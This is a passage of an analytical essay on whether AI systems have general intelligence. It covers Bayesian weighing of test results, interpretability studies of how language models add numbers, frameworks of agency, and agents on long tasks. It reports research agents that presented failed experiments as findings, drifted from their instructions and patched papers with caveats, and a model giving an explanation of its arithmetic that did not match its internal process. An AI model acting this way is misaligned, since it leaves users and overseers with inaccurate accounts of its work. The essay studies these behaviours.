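Some odd failures will remain after every control. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect such failures even from highly intelligent machines. They define general intelligence as the capacity to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Like Barack and Jaegle, they reject a single scale of intelligence, in their case because there is no natural way to weigh so many goals and environments against each other. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we are used to its pattern of strengths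 and weaknesses, and they think artificial intelligence is likely to be "strange" because a system with a different structure will succeed and fail at different things.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example comes from programs that label photographs. Researchers can change a picture too slightly for people to see and cause a program that had labelled it correctly to mislabel it. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that these programs had built only a "Potemkin village" and had not learned the underlying concepts. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that a program can recognise objects well by an alien method, which will have its own blind spots. People have blind spots too. We fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to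 a creature that doesn't, but nobody takes them as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

They also argue that one impressive result, such as a high score on an IQ test, doesn't establish general intelligence, just as one bizarre error doesn't refute it.

A defender of the argument can accept most of this and still object to the comparison with illusions. Illusions are fairly rare in ordinary life, and we can correct for them by measuring the lines. The seven models in the Potemkin study failed between a quarter and two-fifths of the time when applying concepts they had just defined to ordinary cases. The defender can also point out that the fourth step requires only doubt. On the reasoning Grzankowski and colleagues describe, a model that has a capability should do well on any task for which that capability is enough. When it fails such a task, the capability becomes a worse explanation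 of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it. They accept this inference in principle, provided that nothing else explains the failure equally well.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that an odd error doesn't on its own demonstrate a lack of general intelligence, but they overstate their case when they say that sceptics can't justifiably use such an error as evidence against it. That would be true only if intelligent and unintelligent systems were equally likely to make the error. If unintelligent systems make it even slightly more often, the error is some evidence against general intelligence, though it may be weak.

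The view that specific capacities are constitutive is much more convincing for particular concepts than for general intelligence. Being able to recognise haiku is plausibly part of understanding the concept of a haiku, and not just something that usually accompanies it. If a model defined "haiku" perfectly but classified poems at random, even with every auxiliary demand of the task removed, it would not understand the concept, however strange its intelligence. It might still understand many other concepts.

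### How much a success and a failure are worth

We can express this disagreement in numbers. The earlier calculation with Bayes's theorem began after a system's performance had impressed us. Here we also consider how much it should have impressed us. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose we start with even odds that a person has a general capacity, and the person then passes a test of general performance but fails a test of a specific capacity. Assume the two results are independent once we know whether the person has the general capacity. If people with the general capacity pass the general test with probability 0.95 and people without it pass with probability 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 and raises our belief from 50 to 95 per cent. If people with the general capacity fail the specific test with probability 0.02 and people without it fail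 with probability 0.6, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.6, or one thirtieth. The odds fall to 19/30, which lowers our belief to 39 per cent.

Both tests are weaker evidence when applied to a language model. A model without the capacity might still pass the general test half the time, because its training text contained so many similar questions. Passing then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and our belief rises to 66 per cent. A model with the capacity might fail the specific test with probability 0.3, because of how it splits text into tokens or some other peculiarity of its structure, while a model without it might fail with probability 0.6. The failure halves the odds to 0.95, and our belief falls to 49 per cent, close to the 50 per cent we started with.

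An unfamiliar structure therefore makes both the success and the failure weaker evidence of a model's abilities. People who judge models often discount only one of the two, and their conclusion depends heavily on which one.

| | Failure judged as if by a person | Failure judged as if by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Success judged as if by a person** | 39% | 90% |
| **Success judged as if by a machine** | 6% | 49% |

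A sceptic who says that the model passed because of its training text, but that no intelligent being would fail to count, ends up at 6 per cent. An enthusiast who takes the success at face value and blames the failure on tokens ends up at 90 per cent. Both apply human standards to half of the evidence and machine standards to the other half. Mixing standards this way needs a separate argument for each test. It could be justified, for example, if a control had shown that tokens caused the failure and the general test used a kind of problem unlike anything in the training text.

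We can learn more from behaviour by testing a model on several new kinds of task. If each success multiplies the odds by 1.9, five independent successes multiply them by about 25, which is more than the factor of 19 for a single success by a person. If the same body of training text could explain all five, they are little more evidence than one success. Similarly, repeated failures that all come from the way a model splits up its text should count as one failure.

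## How a language model adds two numbers

All of these odds are based on models' answers. Researchers can also look inside a network to see how it reaches its answers, which bears directly on the complaint that language models have no organised parts. A model that lacks the human parts might have no functional decomposition, or it might have one that nobody would have guessed. Addition is a good test case because we know how schoolchildren do it, and researchers can run all 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100.

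### Finding a part and then altering it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of simple units, called neurons, that respond to activity in the layers below, and the activity at the top determines the next token. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for dealing with this problem, developed by a team at Anthropic. The team trains a second network, the "replacement model", to imitate the original model's neurons using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match something a person can name. The team then traces how strongly each active feature affects later ones and draws a diagram of how the model reached one answer.

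The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers turn a group of features up or down in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the diagram implies. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports using this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered Austin. The diagram showed features for Texas between the question and the answer, suggesting that Haiku had not simply memorised a similar sentence. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California, Haiku answered Sacramento.

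Merely detecting Texas in the model's activity would have been weaker evidence. As Millière and Buckner point out, a network can contain information it doesn't use.

### 36 + 59

To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku instead computes the sum's approximate size and its last digit at the same time. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95.

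It may seem surprising that this works without carrying. But any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate *m* is enough to pick out the right one whenever

|m − (a + b)| < 5.

An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The estimate already includes the carried 1 because it is an estimate of the whole sum, last digits included.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by suppressing features. Without the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. Without the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same pattern would give 92. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits. The effects on the two paths are more convincing. Suppressing a last-digit feature left the size path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size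 features did not affect the last-digit path. This double dissociation suggests that the two paths are nearly independent, like two of Simon's rooms.

The diagram also has a step that the model could not do without. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough, which we can take to mean above zero. Suppose that a feature tried to recognise a sum of 5 directly, with an input u that depends on the first number and an input v that depends on the second. Then

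[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)],

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. Something has to come between the numbers and their sum, and in Haiku it is a set of memorised pairs such as 6 + 9. Most people have memorised the same pairs. So a network built from such units needs some organisation even to add single digits, though not the organisation of school arithmetic.

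When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found the same features behind the answer as before, with no sign of carrying. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating human explanations, while training shaped its way of adding separately. People also sometimes give a textbook reason for a judgement they reached in another way. But it does mean that we can't find out which parts a model has by asking it. (A model that writes out its working before it answers may well carry the 1 on the page. That is a different procedure, and the page does some of the work.)

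### Where the method stops and where it doesn't

The child's rule works for numbers of any length, but the two-path method fails on long ones because its estimate must be within 5 of the answer however large the numbers are. For a sum of about ten billion, the error must be less than one part in a billion. A model that adds long numbers correctly in one go must do something more to get the middle digits right.

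The parts of the method apply much more widely. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit addition problem. These included academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of the volume, 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 was due to last about 39 minutes. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Haiku used the 9 as a step towards 27 instead of giving it as the answer.

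The model can apply one memorised sum to problems that don't look like arithmetic, a kind of reuse that Block's lookup table lacks.

### A bag of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already looked for the components that do arithmetic in four models with downloadable weights, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than a proper algorithm or memorized answers. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their combined effect makes the correct answer, 158, the most probable.

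In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule they could describe. They then switched off the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The rules therefore contribute to the answers, but they overlap enough that the model still solves most of these problems when one kind is removed.

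The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain its mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. This differs from a child forgetting to carry, which is a missed step in a procedure.

### A set of dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and found that all three represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. One component of the representation grows with the number's size, and the others place the number on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

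On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number *a* sits at an angle of 360a/T degrees, and one adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, ignoring full turns, this gives:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
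| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of ten, so the same noise is less likely to cause an error. Without noise, the circle of 100 would be enough by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for accuracy, much as people do sums with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

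To check that the models use this shape, the researchers ran a model on one problem and inserted its internal state for a number from another problem. They then repeated the test with a simplified state of nine quantities, one for size and two for each circle. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, the simplified state had up to 86 per cent of the full state's effect in moving the model towards the other problem's answer. A smooth curve with the same number of terms but no circles had 37 per cent. This is strong evidence that GPT-J adds with something like the dials. The evidence is weaker for other operations, since the helix did worse than a standard statistical summary for multiplying by 1.5, whole-number division and a simple equation.

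One step is missing. Kantamneni and Tegmark located the layers where the two numbers arrive, those where their sum appears, and those that turn it into an answer. They suspect that the middle layers use a trigonometric identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but could not isolate that calculation in the model.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The findings of the two studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Nikankin and colleagues described what individual neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described the information those neurons take as input, and many rules could use the same representation. For example, a neuron that takes input from the circle of ten will respond to every sum ending in 5, and a researcher who looks only at that neuron will see a narrow rule.

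Ameisen and colleagues interpret the two results in much this way. To them, Haiku's features resemble both the rules in the bag and high- and low-precision versions of the dials. Some of its important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, don't fit on any circle, so the dials are probably not the whole method. Some rules also feed into others, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer the term "graph of heuristics" to an unordered bag. In Cummins's terms, a graph has components, as a bag does, but also the organisation that Thomson's bonds lacked.

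Whether this counts as an algorithm is still in dispute. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums below 100 right, and a schoolchild who scored that low would not have mastered carrying. Llama 3.1 got 98 per cent with a similar representation. These scores don't settle the question, because a system could get the same score by applying an exact rule unreliably or by using a set of approximate rules that usually agree.

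Research in 2026 has looked for the same mechanisms in other tasks. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. To find the month four months after October, for example, a model could add 10 and 4 and then convert 14 to February, without a special circular representation of the twelve months. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) proposes that different operations and kinds of input share a numerical frame. Both papers support the view that models reuse general mechanisms for numbers. But a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic is still an open problem, according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

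### Organisation above a single skill

A system could have a well-organised method for addition and still be a collection of unrelated skills. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for larger divisions within models, using a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a brain. They compared each model's activity on sentences with its activity on strings of meaningless words, and picked out the units that responded most selectively to sentences. Switching those units off severely damaged performance on language tests in the 18 models they studied, whereas switching off the same number of random units did not. They found comparable groups of units for reasoning and for social understanding in only some of the models.

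This resembles the division between language and reasoning in people like S.A., but a language model receives even logic problems as text, so it is hard to test what it could do without its language units.

Planning is one of the capacities on the argument's list, and Lindsey and colleagues found signs of it in rhyming verse. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model missed them.

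A general capacity also needs a way for one skill to use another's results. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the human mind has a "global workspace", a small shared store whose contents are available to many specialised processes. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues claimed that language models have something comparable. If they do, this shared store would matter more to the argument than any single skill, because it would explain how separate skills combine. The strongest evidence would be that blocking the store impairs tasks that combine several skills but leaves each skill intact on its own.

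Akarsh Kumar and colleagues give a reason for pessimism in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing images they liked. The researchers trained others to draw the same pictures by the usual method. Changing one connection in the bred skull network might open or close the mouth, while a similar change in the trained one tended to distort several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because ideas that should be separate interfere with each other.

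The comparison shows that networks with very different internal organisation can produce identical output, and unlike Block's table, these networks exist. But a network that draws one skull does not need to learn what skulls have in common. A language model trained on trillions of words has to reuse what it learns, and the 6 + 9 feature suggests that it sometimes does. Other evidence points to a more fractured organisation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were important only for that operation. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. That result may come from their method, since larger replacement models split concepts into narrower features.

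### What the methods can miss

The published diagrams show cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small fraction of what happens in the model. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half of the cases. When the researchers altered a feature, the replacement matched the original's response fairly well one layer later, but progressively less well after that.

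The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, without explaining why. For example, when Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed that it chose option B because something had marked B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

Researchers also risk finding the parts they are looking for. Bechtel and Richardson's warning about decomposition applies here, because people choose the labels. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons into categories that made sense to humans. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for 6 + 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", and discovered the mistake only because they could run every two-digit sum. Similar mistakes would be much harder to catch elsewhere, since nobody can test, for example, every request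 that a model might refuse.

Some controls reduce this risk. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels before testing them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a scrambled order and found that this helix had no causal effect, so their method doesn't always find a helix that has one.

The absence of carrying may have more to do with how the studied models tokenize numbers than with language models in general. People carry because they work digit by digit, and a model that receives 36 as a single token has less need to. Most of this research is biased towards numbers that fit in a single token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for example, restricts its arithmetic experiments to one Llama model because the other two it studied split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues say that models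 that receive separate digits might work differently.

### What "no decomposition" can still mean

Language models do have organised parts for adding small numbers. Researchers have found such parts in several models, and altering them changed the answers in mostly predictable ways. Someone who says that a model lacks decomposition could mean that it doesn't divide the problem into the steps people use. This seems to be true of how Haiku handles carrying, but it is no more damaging than the governor's lack of a step for calculating where to set the valve. Or they could mean that the parts are too fractured for the model to use in new situations. This is the most serious version of the complaint, and it has to be settled one ability at a time. In most cases, nobody has looked for organised parts or the methods have failed. Because these methods reveal only part of what a model computes, failing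 to find organised parts is weak evidence that there are none.

Whether a patchwork of heuristics counts as a general ability to add depends on what "general" means. Haiku can apply its addition to bare sums, citations and tables, while many people can't apply a rule they learned at school that widely. It would be odd to deny that Haiku can add small numbers because it uses estimates and last digits, since some people who are good at mental arithmetic do much the same. But adding numbers of any length requires a procedure that extends to longer numbers, and neither the two paths nor the dials, as researchers have traced them, extend in this way. A model may be able to add numbers of any length when it writes out its working, which most people also need to do.

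Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would accept most of this but still deny that it has much to do with intelligence. They point out that a calculator contains many efficient mechanisms for arithmetic, yet nobody calls it intelligent, because it can't draw analogies between them or modify one to make another. In their view, a gifted mathematician is someone who achieves more with fewer resources, often with rather poor calculators, and not a vast collection of calculators. They see the enormous complexity of the diagrams as a sign that language models achieve more by using more resources.

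Krakauer and colleagues are right that skill at addition, however a system achieves it, doesn't establish general intelligence. Their comparison with a calculator is less fair. A calculator adds only when someone enters a sum, while Haiku used the same 6 + 9 feature to date a journal volume, after somehow detecting that addition was needed. That falls well short of discovering an analogy between gravity and electrostatics, the kind of achievement they have in mind. But it is a small example of one part serving several purposes, and general capacities need many more such parts.

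## AI agents on long tasks and the parts of agency

A language model can add two small numbers in a single step, but an agent that builds a website or runs a series of experiments has to take hundreds of steps, put them in a sensible order and notice when one goes wrong. If agency rests on more specific capacities, long tasks should show which of them current agents have and how much it matters when one is weak. Researchers don't agree on what those capacities are.

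### Dividing up agency

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the companies selling agents define them differently. OpenAI emphasises that agents do tasks independently, and Anthropic that they direct their own processes and use of tools. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a single definition and list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

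1. **Representation:** detecting and representing the surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it.
2. **Goal-directedness:** having goals and using its resources to pursue them.
3. **Expectation:** working out how valuable each available action is likely to be.
4. **Decision-making:** choosing an action and starting it.
5. **Planning and self-monitoring:** forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
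6. **Learning:** noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. **Autonomy:** doing all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton describe agents by a profile of seven capacities rather than ranking them on one scale. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle, so they count it as an agent with a low profile. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. The capacities depend on each other, however. Expectation combines the first two, and learning requires an expectation that can turn out wrong, so the list is something like a functional decomposition.

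*Understanding Artificial Agency*, by Dung, describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Bacteria have a little of the first three, while the last two take some intelligence. But a high degree of the last two doesn't require a high degree of all the others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, may plan and reason as well as anyone and still have almost no efficacy. Dung takes his account of planning from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which lists four characteristics of increasing agency and deliberately draws no line between agents and everything else.

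The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes an ordered hierarchy in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). Lizards pursue goals, mammals such as squirrels imagine the results of an action before choosing it, great apes reason about causes, and humans form joint goals and hold each other to norms. Each kind of agent keeps the capacities of the earlier kinds. This comes closest to the hierarchy in the argument, but it describes a single line of descent, and a machine didn't have to develop the earlier kinds of agency first.

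Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas separate the parts of agency most completely. They divide agency into goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity (the means to carry out a plan), and argue that each can sit in a separate system. When a driver follows a route from a map application, the driver has the goal and the car, and the application does the planning. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies nearly everything except the goal. If Cotton-Barratt and Douglas are right, there may be machines that plan very well but have no goals of their own, which could not happen in Tomasello's sequence.

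### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of agents on long tasks, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and gave agents the same tasks. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people two hours, though the agent may need much more or less time. In 2025 the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

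According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon comes from a logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, such a curve amounts to

odds of success = (h / t)^b,

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* is how steeply success declines. An 80 per cent chance means odds of four to one, so

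80 per cent horizon = h / 4^(1/b).

If *h* is ten hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of two and a half hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about six minutes. A manager who needs reliable work will therefore find the agent much less capable than the headline figure suggests.

We should expect a gap like this even if each step of a long task is as easy as each step of a short one, so the gap alone does not show that agents lack a special capacity for long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, imagine an agent that bakes a cake with 98 per cent accuracy and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.98 and no mistake can be undone. The chance of getting every step right is about 80 per cent after 11 steps and 50 per cent after 34, so tasks the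 agent completes 80 per cent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

If the agent notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of success doesn't fall to 50 per cent until about step 346. Self-monitoring has made it capable of tasks ten times as long without making it any better at the individual steps. Here a specific capacity clearly supports a general one, in a way that doesn't depend on anything peculiar to animals. But we can't tell from the time horizon alone whether an agent improved by making fewer mistakes or by correcting more of them.

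Measurement error may also explain part of the gap. METR's estimates of how long people take are uncertain, so some tasks it counts as long are really short, and some it counts as short are really long. This makes agents seem to succeed on long tasks and fail on short ones more often than they do. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by about 20 per cent, though it could not rule out no correction or a much larger one. With these corrections, a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours would become seven hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two hours would become 2.4 hours, reducing the ratio between them from five to about three.

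METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. Finding the point where an agent fails half the time requires enough tasks on which it fails. If an agent can do most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve into a range with hardly any data.

Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models see poorly. It estimates a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee in the real world. So a long horizon in software doesn't show how long an agent can pursue goals in general, because an agent that could plan for a week might still fail to find the right button on a screen.

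Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs most models in its own harness, about eight times on each task, and a different harness could give the same model a different horizon. The effect of harnesses is clearest in a set of puzzle games.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based grid games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean the model solved 60 per cent of the games.

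In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra's results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
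|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Reasoning effort affects performance a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. In the standard harness, models do worse with low effort than with none, possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible notes, which that harness keeps.

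OpenAI had noticed the problem earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own later results with Astra support it.

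The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite lesson in its headline. It reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness. This shows that the harness matters, but the adapter returns the model's own thoughts to it and contains no information about the games. Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with much the same help, so the help alone was not enough. The comparison is rough, because Sol played the public games and Astra's figures come from a partly private set. It makes little sense to divide the 99.9 per cent between the model and the harness, much as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

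On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed in some set of conditions. Keeping a record of its own reasoning looks more like one of those conditions than an extra mind, which suggests that Astra itself has the capacity. The record also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the people who set the baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The standard harness tests a player in that state. This is a useful test of how well a model chooses what to write down, but a low score is weak evidence that the model can't plan or learn a rule.

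ARC Prize describes another harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize seems right to treat these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human players had no such tools.

The games are limited in that their rules never change, each has a definite way to win, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

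### Good engineering and rejected papers

Research has no fixed rules of this kind and no obvious point at which someone has won. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and a separate computing budget. The papers' authors then graded what the agent wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference.

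The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced two complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, and their problems came mostly from what they did next. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use, although they could check the balance at any time.

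Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent some of this. After trial runs in which agents explored too little, they added a rule that the agent could not start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough. The final agents still committed too early. Another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, acted as a reviewer. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than going back to design a better study.

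A defender of the argument could say that the agents failed because some of their specific capacities were weak, as the argument implies, even though all the parts seem to have been present. Chai and Railton's fifth capacity is to form plans and carry them out, and their sixth is to notice errors and revise expectations. The agents were much better at forming plans and noticing errors than at carrying out plans and revising expectations. I find this explanation more convincing than the idea that they had everything except a further ingredient called research ability. But it is easy to blame any failure on a weak part afterwards, so the explanation needs a test. If an agent with a better way of deciding when to start again wrote good papers, that would be strong evidence for it.

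Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and found nearly all the same failures, so the failures were probably not due only to Opus 4.8 or its harness. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Until then, their results describe agents from mid-2026 and are no reason to think the next ones will fail in the same way.

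### When a part from the harness counts

The reviewer in these experiments found the flaws but did little for the agent. The preserved reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 adapter, however, changed almost everything Astra did. This suggests that a component supplied by a harness counts as present in the agent if its output guides what the agent does next in the way that component is supposed to, not merely if it is attached.

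The rule concerns the agent, which by definition includes the harness. A memory store can be as much a part of an agent as the hippocampus is of a person. That doesn't mean the model itself has the memory, and people often switch between the agent and the model when they make claims about "Claude" or "GPT".

Credit for a skill also depends on where the skill came from. An agent's success at mazes is its own when it writes the maze solver during the game, as Astra does, but mostly the developer's when the solver was built into the harness. We can tell these cases apart by keeping the harness fixed and changing the tasks, since a general store of notes will still help with a new kind of game and a maze solver will not. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its open-source harness, compared with 30.16 per cent in the standard one. This is the company's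 own result for its own product, and before concluding anything about Opus 5, we would want to know which games it played and whether anyone had adjusted the harness to them.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that adding parts in this way leaves a deeper problem, and they conclude that these systems are not normal agents. The model underneath still keeps no state between calls, can give different answers to the same question, and may change course because of a small change in wording. Any continuity the agent has depends on how someone stores and selects its history, so an earlier decision can be lost if the record leaves it out.

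The ARC-AGI-3 scores support the claim of fragility, since one change in what the harness kept raised the same model's score from 35 per cent to 97. But the higher score also shows that an agent can be very consistent when its record is good. People also depend on one part, the hippocampus, for their continuity, as developmental amnesia shows, and we don't say that a healthy person's memory belongs only to that part. The more important difference is that an outsider can easily edit an agent's history without the agent noticing. This makes the agent less trustworthy, and perhaps less autonomous, but it doesn't mean that the agent lacks memory while its record is intact.

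### A profile of current agents

With that rule, we can fill in Chai and Railton's seven capacities. The evidence comes from the 2026 studies already described.

| Capacity | What agents have done | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Astra's notes tracked objects, positions and rules in unfamiliar games | Horizons for using a computer by sight are far shorter than for software |
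| Goal-directedness | Astra worked out what counted as winning without instructions | The research agents drifted away from explicit instructions |
| Expectation | Astra wrote code to check its predictions against what happened | The games are predictable; evidence from open-ended work is lacking |
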